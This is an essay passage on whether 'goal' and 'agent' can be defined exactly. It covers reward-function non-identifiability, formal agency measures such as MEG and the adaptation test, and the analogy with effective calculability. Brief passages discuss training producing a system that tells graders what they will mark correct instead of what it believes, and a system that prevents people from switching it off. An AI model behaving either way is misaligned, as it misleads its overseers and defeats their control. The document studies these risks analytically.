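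Any reward function fits any policy, since there could be a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. Preferring the simplest account does not single out the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest program that writes it out. Any account that fits has to determine the policy, and a short program can construct each of the three accounts above from the policy, so these three are about as simple as any account that fits can be. Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible account from its exact opposite, because adding two minus signs turns one into the other.

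This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that gives their favourite account a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account of a person is more complex than the strange ones, because it has to include exactly how biased the person is. For instance, it has to include why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

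It may seem that the difference between R and −R is only one of notation, as when engineers minimize costs instead of maximizing rewards. But it matters to anyone who wants to help. A friend who thinks the woman maximizes R will hand her the umbrella when it rains, and one who thinks she minimizes −R will hide it. In practice, friends usually get this right. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. (Davidson similarly held that we can only attribute beliefs and desires together.)

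### Different rewards for a perfect planner

Suppose we assume that a system plans perfectly. Its behaviour still doesn't determine its reward function. Let γ be a discount between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its value, and let Φ be a function that gives each state any number we like, except that it gives 0 to states where everything ends. If R(s, a, s') is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s', we can define a new reward function by potential shaping:

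R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

For example, a man at his office can go straight home or go to the bakery first. Let γ = 0.5, Φ(office) = 2, Φ(bakery) = 20 and Φ(home) = 0.

| Step | R | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | R' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office to home | 4 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |
| Office to bakery | 0 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 8 |
| Bakery to home | 10 | 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |
| Staying at the bakery | 0 | 10 − 20 = −10 | −10 |

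Under R, going straight home is worth 4 and going by the bakery is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. Under R', they are worth 2 and 8 + 0.5 × (−10) = 3, so he goes to the bakery in both cases. Staying there forever is worth 0 under R and −10 − 5 − 2.5 − … = −20 under R'. Going home from the bakery is worth 10 and −10, which is better than staying in both cases. But someone who saw only R' might think that he loves the bakery and dreads going home.

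Shaping has no effect on his choices because when he leaves a place, he gives back whatever he gained by arriving there. Every possible future from the office becomes worth exactly Φ(office) = 2 less, so their order stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping never changes which policies are best in any environment. They studied extra rewards that engineers add as hints to help a program learn faster, and they traced some well-known bugs to hints without this form. They also proved that, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, no other kind of change preserves the best policies in every environment.

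In a single known environment, many more reward functions are indistinguishable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what different kinds of data would leave undetermined about a reward function, even in unlimited amounts (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022). The table gives some of their results.

| Data | What the data leave open |
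|---|---|
| All the best policies | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| A noisy policy that favours better actions | Shaping, and any change that keeps the average reward of each action the same |
| Choices between lotteries over whole histories | Multiplying by a positive number, shaping with the same Φ for every starting state, and rewards for steps the system can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons between pieces of behaviour of any length | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

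Noisy comparisons reveal the most because of an assumption about how people make mistakes. In the simplest version, if the total reward of one piece of behaviour is d higher than that of another, a judge prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). If she prefers it 73% of the time, the difference is 1, and if she prefers it 88% of the time, the difference is 2. If she never made mistakes, her choices would reveal only the order of the rewards. But an observer can learn from her mistakes only if he already knows what pattern they follow. That requires an assumption about the planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann's argument shows he can't get from behaviour alone.

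### A goal as a whole class of reward functions

If some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour, we could treat the whole class of equivalent functions as the goal. We already do this with utility, since nobody asks whether the film's real utility is 0.6 or 40. Skalse and colleagues give a general method. They choose something that a reward function R determines, such as the set of best policies, written f(R), and count two reward functions as equivalent if f(R₁) = f(R₂). This relation is transitive because equality is, so the problem with the exam papers can't arise. The method also works well in practice, because any member of the class will do if someone only wants to compute a best policy for the same environment.

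But as with algorithms, the choice of f depends on what we want the concept for, and reward functions that belong in the same class in one environment may not in another. Suppose that pressing a button lights a green lamp or a red lamp with equal probability, and not pressing earns nothing. R₁ gives 1 for either lamp, while R₂ gives 10 for green and −8 for red. Pressing is worth 1 on average under both, so a perfect planner presses the button with either reward function. If a fault then makes the lamp always red, pressing is still worth 1 under R₁ but −8 under R₂.

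Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Two reward functions that gave an action the same average value in training can give it completely different values in a new environment where the action's likely outcomes are different. The proof requires rewards that depend on what happens after the action, as they do with the lamps. Shaping doesn't cause this problem, because R and R' have the same best policies in every environment.

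We could therefore put two reward functions in the same class only if they have the same best policies in every possible environment. Each class would then contain only shaped and rescaled versions of one function, and a difference that matters in some new situation would count as a difference of goal. But training covers only some environments, so we usually couldn't tell from it which class a system's goal belongs to. In the same way, "the shortest month" and "the second month" could refer to different months only if the calendar were reformed.

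Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) apply this to honesty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe an AI system that answers questions about the weather while its developers mark the answers. Training could produce a system that reports what it believes, or one that gives whatever answer the developers would mark as correct. If the developers never make a mistake in training, both get full marks. Their answers differ later, for example when a faulty instrument misleads the developers but not the system. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method relying only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

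*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) shows how much training can leave open. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some of the agents then went through a second stage of training with a second goal. The training mazes contained only the goal object, so "reach the cross" and "reach the red thing" earned the same reward. Brown and Young then tested each agent in new mazes with two objects, running each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects 100 times.

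The agents had fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually affected the preferences more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even when the second stage did not reward them. So two agents that finished with the same training task could prefer different objects in a new maze, and knowing only that both had mastered the task would not have been enough to predict this.

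*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives limits on what a system could do in a new environment from its behaviour in an old one, assuming the system is competent. But these limits still leave a range of possible behaviour, because systems with different models of the world may have behaved the same way so far.

### Goals fixed by what is inside

We can also identify a system's goal by looking inside it. The goal is then whatever plays a certain part in producing the system's actions, such as a stored target that it compares with expected results. This works well for simple machines that someone designed. For example, the setting on a thermostat's dial is a physical thing, and turning it predictably changes what the thermostat does.

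Mechanism also separates two of the accounts of the woman with the umbrella, if we imagine a robot that behaves as she does. If the robot follows a fixed rule, it has no reward to change. If it compares stored rewards, we could raise the reward for leaving the umbrella at home in the rain from 0 to 2, and the robot would start getting wet. But mechanism doesn't separate R from −R so easily. A robot that always picks the action with the smallest stored number might be sensibly avoiding penalties or perversely avoiding rewards, and its circuit would be the same either way.

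Nobody has labelled the parts of a trained network, and the network may have no separate part that stores a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports a test on up to 1,000 simple networks, each of which had learned one of two tasks. A second program could not identify which task each network had learned, but results from such small networks are weak evidence about large ones.

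Even if we could read mechanisms perfectly, we would have to say when two different mechanisms contain the same goal, much as we have to say when two programs express the same algorithm. Imagine a program that finds the quickest way home from any of 1,000 street corners by comparing travel times. To save work, a programmer stores its answers one corner at a time, until all 1,000 are stored. Changing the travel times could at first change the route from any corner, but it has no effect once the program only looks up stored answers. Storing any single answer doesn't seem to remove the program's goal of getting home quickly, so any sharp line between having the goal and lacking it would be a decision, as it was with the exam papers. But we can say exactly which of two versions relies more on the travel times by counting the corners from which changing them could still change the route.

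## Whether formal definitions of agency agree

People may partly choose where to draw any sharp line between having a goal and lacking one. It would still be striking if people who started from different ideas kept drawing it in the same place.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose there are ten equally natural ways to make a vague concept precise, and three people each pick one independently. The chance that all three pick the same one is 1 in 100. Now suppose that existing usage favours one of the ten, and that each person independently finds it with probability 0.8. The chance that all three pick it is 0.8³, or about 51%. Agreement is therefore about 50 times more likely if existing usage favours one option, so agreement is evidence that it does.

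The calculation assumes that the three people work independently. If they had the same teacher and took the same first step, they might well agree even if the concept had no target. Kreisel worried about a systematic error of this kind in the definitions of calculability.

Verbal definitions of agency agree fairly well. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) describes them as "not particularly controversial". Its working definition of an agent is roughly a distinct entity that perceives, acts and has a goal. But this definition is very weak, since it allows any goal for any agent. Wooldridge and Jennings, whom Bent quotes, wrote in 1995 that the term "defies attempts to produce a single universally accepted definition". Both remarks can be true, because people who agree on the words "acts" and "goal" may still disagree about how to make them exact.

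Three exact definitions, from 2018, 2022 and 2024, are a good test of whether formal definitions of agency agree, though they are not independent. All three start from Dennett's idea that we may treat a system as having goals when this helps explain or predict what it does. DeepMind researchers worked on all three, and the two later papers share two authors, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt. Disagreement between the definitions would therefore be more informative than agreement, which would be weak evidence of a determinate target.

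We can apply all three definitions to one example, adapted from the two later papers. A mouse stands between two tunnels, one to a square on the left and the other to a square on the right. In each trial there is cheese in one of the squares, each equally likely, and the mouse can smell which. In 90% of trials, it chooses the tunnel that leads to the cheese.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device description states directly what the system does in response to each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually does whatever serves that goal best. Starting from even odds, they use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable it is that the system is an agent:

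P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

If the only goal we consider is getting the cheese, an agent description of the mouse has one unknown, the probability ε of a mistake. Orseau and colleagues treat all values of ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the mouse gets the cheese in k trials out of n, then

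A = ∫₀¹ (1 − ε)ᵏ εⁿ⁻ᵏ dε = k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!

A device description has two unknowns, because the mouse's response to smelling cheese on the left can be unrelated to its response to smelling cheese on the right. So D is the product of two such fractions, one for each side.

Suppose we watch ten trials, five with the cheese on each side, and the mouse makes one mistake, on the right. Then A = 9!1!/11! = 1/110, and D = 1/6 × 1/30 = 1/180. The probability that the mouse is an agent is 180/290, or about 62%. After a single trial it would have been 50%, since A and D would both be 1/2. After 100 trials with five mistakes on each side, it is about 87%. The agent description does better because it uses one number for both sides.

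Whether a mouse counts as an agent depends on which goals we consider in advance. A mouse that went left in all ten trials would have about a 99% probability of being a device. But if we add "reach the left square" to the list of goals and give the two goals equal weight, the same mouse has a 62% probability of being an agent.

Orseau and colleagues tested their definition on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The definition classified the triangle as a device when it ran in circles. It also did so when the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, although an observer might be tempted to say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. It classified the triangle as an agent even when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

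Orseau and colleagues also describe a more general version that considers every computable device and gives shorter programs more weight. One of these programs is a general planner, and adding a goal to it turns any agent description into a slightly longer device description. The evidence that something is an agent can therefore never exceed a fixed amount. They suggest reducing this problem by also penalizing programs that take a long time to run.

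### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to stop the water in a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

Their test requires experiments. For the mouse, they would go roughly as follows:

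1. List the variables: which tunnel the mouse chooses, which square it reaches, and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a mechanism, which is the rule by which it depends on earlier variables. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy.
2. Change one mechanism and keep the others fixed. For example, cross the tunnels so that the left one leads to the right square, and give the mouse enough trials to find out. If it starts to go left when it smells cheese on the right, its policy has adapted.
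3. Check that it adapted because of the effects of its choice. If both tunnels led to the same place, the mouse would have no reason to respond to further changes.
4. Find out what it adapted for. Give the mouse cheese at random, wherever it goes. If it then stops caring whether the tunnels are crossed, it wanted to reach a particular square only as a means of getting the cheese.

A mouse that passes is an agent, its choice of tunnel is its decision, and the cheese is its goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, this procedure finds all the decisions and goals in a system and assigns them to the right agents. One assumption is that every agent chooses optimally, so the proof covers our mouse only if its mistakes have some cause other than its choices, as when the mouse in their version of the example slips on ice.

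The 90% figure does not affect the verdict. A mouse that can learn and one with a fixed habit might have identical records until somebody crosses the tunnels.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to prediction, but they give a degree instead of a verdict. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Let the utility U be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For every average utility the mouse could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does. In this example, those policies choose the cheese with probability

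q = e^β/(e^β + e^−β)

where β says how strongly the utility influences the choice. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the cheese. MEG measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the mouse than a random guess does:

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ln π_β(D | S) − ln(1/n)]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, π_β is the policy with influence β, D is the choice, S is the position of the cheese, n is the number of options, and E is the average over what the mouse actually does. If there are several decisions, their terms are added.

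For our mouse, the average of ln π_β is 0.9 ln q + 0.1 ln(1 − q). Its derivative, 0.9/q − 0.1/(1 − q), is zero when q = 0.9, which corresponds to β = ln 3, or about 1.10. Therefore

MEG = 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln(1/2) ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37

The score is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats of information. A mouse that chose at random would score 0, and one that always chose the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that chose the cheese 80% of the time would score 0.19, which is the figure in the paper.

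A mouse that avoided the cheese 90% of the time would also score 0.37, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score. The agent-or-device calculation has the same symmetry, because it allows an error probability of 0.9. Both measures can detect that the cheese matters to the mouse, but not whether the mouse is good or consistently bad at getting what it wants.

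As before, the score also depends on the choice of goals. A mouse that always goes left scores 0 if the utility depends on the cheese, and 0.69 if it can depend on which square the mouse reaches.

### A thermostat and a lookup table

Two simple systems show how far the definitions disagree. One is a robot mouse that follows a fixed two-line table: go left if the smell is on the left, and go right if it is on the right. The other is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, each of which happens half the time.

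| System | Probability of being an agent | Would it adapt? | MEG, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living mouse, right 90% of the time | 62% after ten trials | Yes, if it can learn | 0.37 |
| Robot with a fixed table | 77% after ten trials | No | 0.69 |
| Thermostat | About even | No | 0.69 |

The two measures based on prediction rank the robot above the living mouse because the robot makes no mistakes. The test of adaptation ranks the mouse higher because the robot keeps following its table after someone crosses the tunnels.

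Orseau and colleagues informally call the thermostat a borderline case because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The formula for the mouse would give the thermostat 77% as well, but only because it treats the responses to cold and to warmth as unrelated. If we added a device that follows a single rule for both, the thermostat and the robot would both be nearer to 50%. For a complicated system, the agent description can be much simpler than the device description, even if the system only reacts. Their example is AlphaGo's policy network, which can play the board game go well without looking ahead. A full description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is very short.

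Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms. Similarly, they say that the process of training a policy by trial and error is an agent, but that the resulting policy usually isn't, because it no longer changes. We could reconcile some of the verdicts by saying that a thermostat's behaviour is directed at a goal because of its designers. The definitions would then agree about the thermostat's history, but still not about whether it is an agent.

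MacDermott and colleagues also found a problem in the earlier test. It requires someone to label certain variables as mechanisms, but the definition doesn't specify which ones. One can draw essentially the same causal model of the mouse with or without these labels, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version with them. Their own measure doesn't need the labels, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show what the mouse would do in conditions nobody has tried.

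The researchers who proposed these definitions don't seem to think one number is enough to measure agency. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, but they use several scales, such as how many options a system has, how quickly it adapts and how consistently it pursues a goal. They put AlphaGo above humans for consistency and far below them for options. Comparing a chess program with a bacterium is difficult for the same reason. Even if the definitions agreed on each scale, we still wouldn't know how to combine the scales.

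### Absent cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard criticize MEG in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (August 2025) and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, there is no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese, and a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. This is a fair criticism of the definition in words, under which goal-directedness depends only on how well the hypothesis of optimization predicts behaviour. It doesn't work against the formula. If all policies have the same expected utility, the most random policy with that utility is uniformly random and predicts behaviour no better than chance, so every mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard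 reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviour is equally directed at the cheese. But it is equal only in the sense that none of it is directed at the cheese at all.

A better objection is that a hungry mouse searching an empty box for cheese surely has a goal, yet it also scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that MEG measures how much evidence of goal-directedness certain variables provide, and that the absence of such evidence doesn't mean that a system has no goal. This is reasonable, but it means MEG measures something slightly different from the goal-directedness it is named for.

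The black hole case is similar. Suppose the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores 0 for any utility it cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this covers the case, since someone might draw an arrow in the causal model from the mouse's choice to its fate. They are right about the wording of the theorem, which requires that no such path exist. But the proof uses only the fact that all policies have the same expected utility. That is still true when the arrow is there but makes no difference, so the score is 0 either way. It would be above 0 only if the utility depended on something the mouse does affect, such as its route.

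Their objection about the granularity of goals is more serious. A mouse that goes towards cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or simply not to be hungry. If these goals coincide in the experiment, they all get the same score. An experimenter could put some yellow wax in the box to test whether the mouse wants cheese or something yellow, but there will always be further distinctions she hasn't tested.

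One of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments shows the problem. They calculated the best policy for a program on a grid with a cliff, where between one and four squares counted as the goal. With four goal squares, the policy's MEG score for the actual goal was 18.9. When they let a neural network search for whichever utility function best predicted the policy, the score was 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if only those were its goal. MEG was therefore higher for a narrower goal than the one the policy was made for. MacDermott and colleagues correctly explain that achieving a goal few policies achieve is better evidence of deliberate pursuit. But this doesn't establish which goal the policy has, and the same gap lets many reward functions fit one policy.

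In the last example, two mice smell the same cheese, and each chooses where to go while watching the other. Each choice influences the other, so the diagram contains a loop, which MEG does not allow. MacDermott and colleagues could reply that no mouse can see a choice the other hasn't made yet, so drawing the moves in order of time removes the loop. They could then treat one mouse as part of the other's surroundings and calculate a score as usual. But the calculation holds the second mouse's habits fixed. If that mouse would respond to a bluff, the score leaves out part of what makes the first mouse's behaviour clever. Methods from game theory can deal with this, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

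The test of adaptation can handle several agents, because it allows loops between their policies. But it would count two cooperating mice as a single agent if they cared equally about either of them finding the cheese. Kenton and colleagues show that their procedure does this with a person and a robot that share exactly the same utility.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures describe how well a model fits a system, not the system itself. That seems true, but it doesn't make the result subjective. Once we have chosen the variables and the utility function, everyone who calculates correctly gets 0.37. People can choose different variables, though, and the definitions give little guidance on which to choose.

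### Looking for goals inside the system

Some of these difficulties come from looking only at behaviour, which is a reason to look inside the network too. A probe is a small program that learns to recognize some property of a network from its internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who trained some networks with sparse rewards, which come only occasionally (for instance, on reaching the goal), and others with dense rewards, which come at nearly every step. Xu and Rivera took sparse rewards to produce goal-directed networks, and trained a probe to tell the two kinds of network apart.

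Such a probe depends on its labels. If sparse rewards don't always produce goals, the probe will learn to recognize sparse training instead. It can extend agreed examples to new cases, but it can't settle a disagreement about the examples. Rajcic and Søgaard add that different mechanisms might implement the same goal, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that only knows it is looking for something yellow may still, in a sense, be looking for cheese.

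Their own probes failed to identify which of two tasks a network had learned. This doesn't refute the approach, because those probes took the networks' raw weights as input, while Xu and Rivera's probe took the activity of networks as they ran. But the failure does show that two networks can learn the same task without a probe detecting the similarity.

### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Everitt and others (2025), whose proposal Rajcic and Søgaard also describe, try to separate wanting from ability. They first measure what a system is capable of, and then how much of this capability it uses for a given task. Suppose our mouse's sense of smell points it to the wrong side in one trial out of ten, and the mouse always follows it. By this standard the mouse is as goal-directed as it could be. MEG would give the mouse 0.37 if the model included only the cheese, and 0.69 if the model included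 what the mouse smelled.

Kagan and colleagues classify systems by how they process information, rather than starting from Dennett's idea. Class I systems pass their input on with little more than a change of strength and some noise. Class II systems transform it by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, past activity changes the rule itself, and under the proposal only these systems can be agents. A mouse that learns meets this condition, but the thermostat and the robot with its table do not.

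Their condition agrees with the test of adaptation on these three cases, and this agreement means more than agreement between papers with the same authors. But the condition is only necessary, and it doesn't require the change to be useful. A system whose rule drifted aimlessly with use could be in Class III, although it would fail the test of adaptation because it doesn't respond to the effects of its actions.

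Other recent definitions differ more, and do not seem to describe the same concept. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* counts a system as an agent only if it has perception, intent, a sense of what matters in the situation, constraints on what it may do, and feedback. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, defines an agent by its balance between curiosity and the drive to keep its options open, and admits that the formal grounds for this are rather weak. On that definition, a mouse that fetched the cheese without learning anything or gaining any options would not be acting as an agent.

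### A squeezing argument for agency

Definitions that disagree might still trap a concept between them, as two exact concepts do in a squeezing argument. For agency, we could take explicit planning as the sufficient condition. A system plans explicitly if it represents its options, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes and carries out the option with the best score. For the necessary condition, we could take being well predicted as a maximizer of some utility function. The argument would be:

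1. Whatever plans explicitly is an agent.
2. Whatever is an agent is well predicted as a utility maximizer.
3. Whatever is well predicted as a utility maximizer plans explicitly.

People could dispute the first two premises. A chess program plans explicitly, but not everyone calls it an agent. The mouse in the empty box seems to be an agent, but no utility function based on cheese predicts where it goes. But the argument fails even if we grant both premises.

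The third premise would have to be a theorem, and it is false. The program that compares travel times to find the quickest way home is a counterexample. If a programmer replaces the comparison with a table of stored answers, the program's policy stays the same, so a utility function that predicted the old version predicts the new one equally well, but the new version does no planning. How well a utility function predicts a system depends only on the system's policy, so good prediction alone cannot imply that the system produces that policy by planning.

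We could try to repair this by weakening the sufficient condition to "has a policy that some explicit planner could have". The third premise is then true, because a planner with the right utility function, and perhaps some random errors, would behave in the same way. But the first premise now implies that the robot and the thermostat are agents, which is what people disagree about. The same weakening was harmless for calculability, because whether a function is calculable doesn't depend on how anyone actually obtained its values, but "agent" applies to the system itself.

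Another repair strengthens the necessary condition by requiring the system to do well under many changes to its environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Jonathan Richens and Everitt, proves that a system which chooses nearly optimally across a wide enough range of changed environments must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The proof recovers the model from the system's choices.

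To illustrate the method, suppose a mouse can no longer smell the cheese, but has learned that in one box the cheese is on the left with some probability x, which we don't know. In a second box the cheese is always on the right. We let the mouse learn that it will face the first box with probability q and the second otherwise. Going left then succeeds with probability qx, and going right with probability 1 − qx, so a mouse that chooses well will switch sides when qx = 0.5. If we vary q and see the mouse switch at q = 0.625, we can infer from its behavior alone that it has learned x = 0.8.

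This is closer to what the squeeze needs, but the theorem shows only that the system contains certain information, not that it uses the information to compare its options. A large enough table, with separate entries for every change in the environment, would pass the test, and we could recover the model from the table too. The stronger condition is also no longer necessary for agency, since people and mice cope badly with many changes but are still agents.

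Most such tables could not exist, so relying on them may seem unfair. A system with 300 yes-or-no observations would need a table with 2³⁰⁰ lines, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Perhaps a theorem could show that any system of a reasonable size that does well in enough situations has to plan. But AlphaGo's policy network is small enough to build, and it plays well without searching through possible moves. To prove that such systems have to plan, someone would have to show that a network like this plans somewhere in its weights, and the quality of its moves doesn't imply that.

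## A community that needs the exact concept

Whether AlphaGo's policy network plans somewhere in its weights may matter a great deal to someone who wants to know how it would play if the rules changed, though it makes no difference to someone who only wants a strong opponent. People who need an exact concept for a particular purpose, as the logicians of the 1930s did, can sometimes settle questions that ordinary usage leaves open, and they have a way to tell when they have succeeded.

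### The decision problem

A formula of first-order logic is provable if one can derive it from the axioms using the rules. The decision problem was to find an effective method for determining whether any given formula is provable. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called this the main problem of mathematical logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they expected someone to solve it. They had some reason to, because logicians already had methods for two simpler cases, propositional logic and formulas whose predicates each describe a single object, such as "x is red" but not "x is left of y".

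The second case shows why nobody needed a definition of "method" at that point, since its procedure can plainly be carried out by rote. Suppose a formula contains only two predicates, A and B. Then an object can be both A and B, only A, only B, or neither. Whether the formula is true depends only on which of these four kinds of object exist. At least one must exist, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possibilities, and the formula is provable exactly when it is true in all of them.

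Nobody found such a method for the whole of first-order logic. Proving that none exists requires an exact definition of "method", because the proof has to cover every possible method. Hilbert had insisted in 1900 that mathematicians can settle every definite problem, either by answering it or by proving that no solution is possible. Church and Turing independently proved in 1936 that no method can decide all of first-order logic. Hilbert and Ackermann removed their optimistic prediction from the next edition of their book.

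The problem helps explain why logicians ignored limits of time and paper. If no method works even with unlimited time, no quick method works either, so the broadest concept gives the strongest result. Computer scientists later needed a different concept because they wanted to know which problems computers could solve in practice. Many chose computability in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

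The decision problem also provided a test for definitions of an effective method. Turing proved only that no Turing machine solves the problem, which answers Hilbert's question only if Turing machines can carry out every effective method. A definition that was too narrow would therefore have failed. For example, a proof that no primitive recursive function solves the problem would not have settled the question. A definition that was somewhat too wide would still have worked, because if nothing in a larger class solves the problem, nothing in a smaller class does.

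The decision problem gave logicians a use for tools that they had mostly made for other reasons, so need doesn't explain where the definitions came from. The idea of a recursive function developed gradually in the work of Hermann Grassmann, Richard Dedekind, Giuseppe Peano and others, long before 1928, and Church first designed the λ-calculus as part of a new foundation for logic.

### Looking for a comparable question about agency

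A comparable question about agency would have to be important and impossible to settle without defining "agent" or "goal". The best candidate is whether we can prove that a training process will never yield a system with a certain goal, such as preventing people from switching it off. We may be able to recognize a system that blatantly pursues this goal even if we have no definition, but a proof has to cover every system that the process could produce.

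As with the decision problem, a definition that is too wide might be enough. Suppose that every system with the bad goal has some exact property D. If we can prove that training never produces a system with D, then it never produces one with the goal, even if D also covers many harmless systems. But it is hard to find a D that includes all the dangerous systems and is still narrow enough for the proof to succeed. "Behaves like a maximizer of some utility function" covers every system, so training always produces systems with that property. "Contains a part that searches through plans" is much narrower, but it misses a system that has stored the results of its planning in a table.

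We could also avoid the word "goal" and try to prove something about behaviour, such as that the system never interferes with its off switch in any of a long list of situations. That would be useful, but people talk about goals largely because they want to know what a system will do in situations not on any list. Some general results about training don't need a definition of "goal" either. To prove that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee an honest system, Friedl and colleagues needed only two policies that get the same marks in training but give different answers later.

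"Effective method" was the only inexact term in Hilbert's question, since logicians already knew exactly what a formula and a proof were. For the question about training, even with a perfect definition of "goal", we would still have to specify which systems the process could produce and which future situations matter before anyone could start on a proof.

### Definitions that hold up under pressure

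John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* that alignment needs exact concepts for a more general reason. If people label outcomes as good or bad, and developers train an AI system to bring about the good ones, two things could go wrong. People will sometimes label a bad outcome as good because it looks good. Even if every label is right, the system may learn a goal that matches the labels only in training.

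Wentworth thinks neither error is very serious until a powerful system optimizes for the wrong thing. The general principle, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. In one well-known story, planners rewarded a Soviet factory for the number of nails it made, and it made tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded it for weight instead, it made nails like lumps of steel.

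Wentworth calls a mathematical definition that keeps working under this kind of pressure a "True Name". One of the examples is about an engineer who wants to stop a device from leaking its secret signals by radio. She might require zero correlation between the secret signal X and the leaked signal Y. To see why this isn't enough, suppose that X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and that Y = X². The correlation is zero, because X and XY both average zero. But anyone who picks up Y knows whether X was 0. The engineer would do better to require zero mutual information, which is

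I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))]

Here P(x, y) is the probability that X = x and Y = y, and the sum is over all pairs that can occur. In this example, the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. It is zero only if X and Y are independent, in which case nothing an eavesdropper calculates from Y helps them guess X.

Wentworth wants definitions of "goal" and "optimizer" that are as good as this, so that researchers can inspect a trained system for anything that pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The test of such a definition would be to show, by both proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect.

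One commenter objected that zero mutual information is impossible to achieve or to confirm. If we toss two fair coins three times each and both happen to land heads, heads, tails, the mutual information in this small sample is 0.92 bits, although the coins have nothing to do with each other. Wentworth replied that approximations are fine as long as they are good everywhere. Let u be what we really want and v an approximation that is never wrong by more than ε. If x maximizes v and y maximizes u, then

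u(x) ≥ v(x) − ε ≥ v(y) − ε ≥ u(y) − 2ε

So we lose at most 2ε by maximizing v. Goodhart's law causes trouble when v is a good approximation only in familiar situations and optimization leads to unfamiliar ones. I(X; Y) = 0 and a very small leak are therefore close in the sense that matters, while a large leak is possible even with zero correlation.

Another commenter suggested that one example is too few to show that such definitions are possible. Calculability is arguably a second example. A diagonal argument shows that the primitive recursive functions leave out some calculable functions, but the same argument doesn't work against the definition of calculability. Both examples come from mathematics, though, so they are only modest evidence that "goal" has a True Name too.

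Robustness is also a way to judge a finished definition, but it gives little help in finding one. A commenter compared it to explaining inertia as whatever makes a thing hard to push, and Wentworth agreed that robustness is not the essential feature of a True Name.

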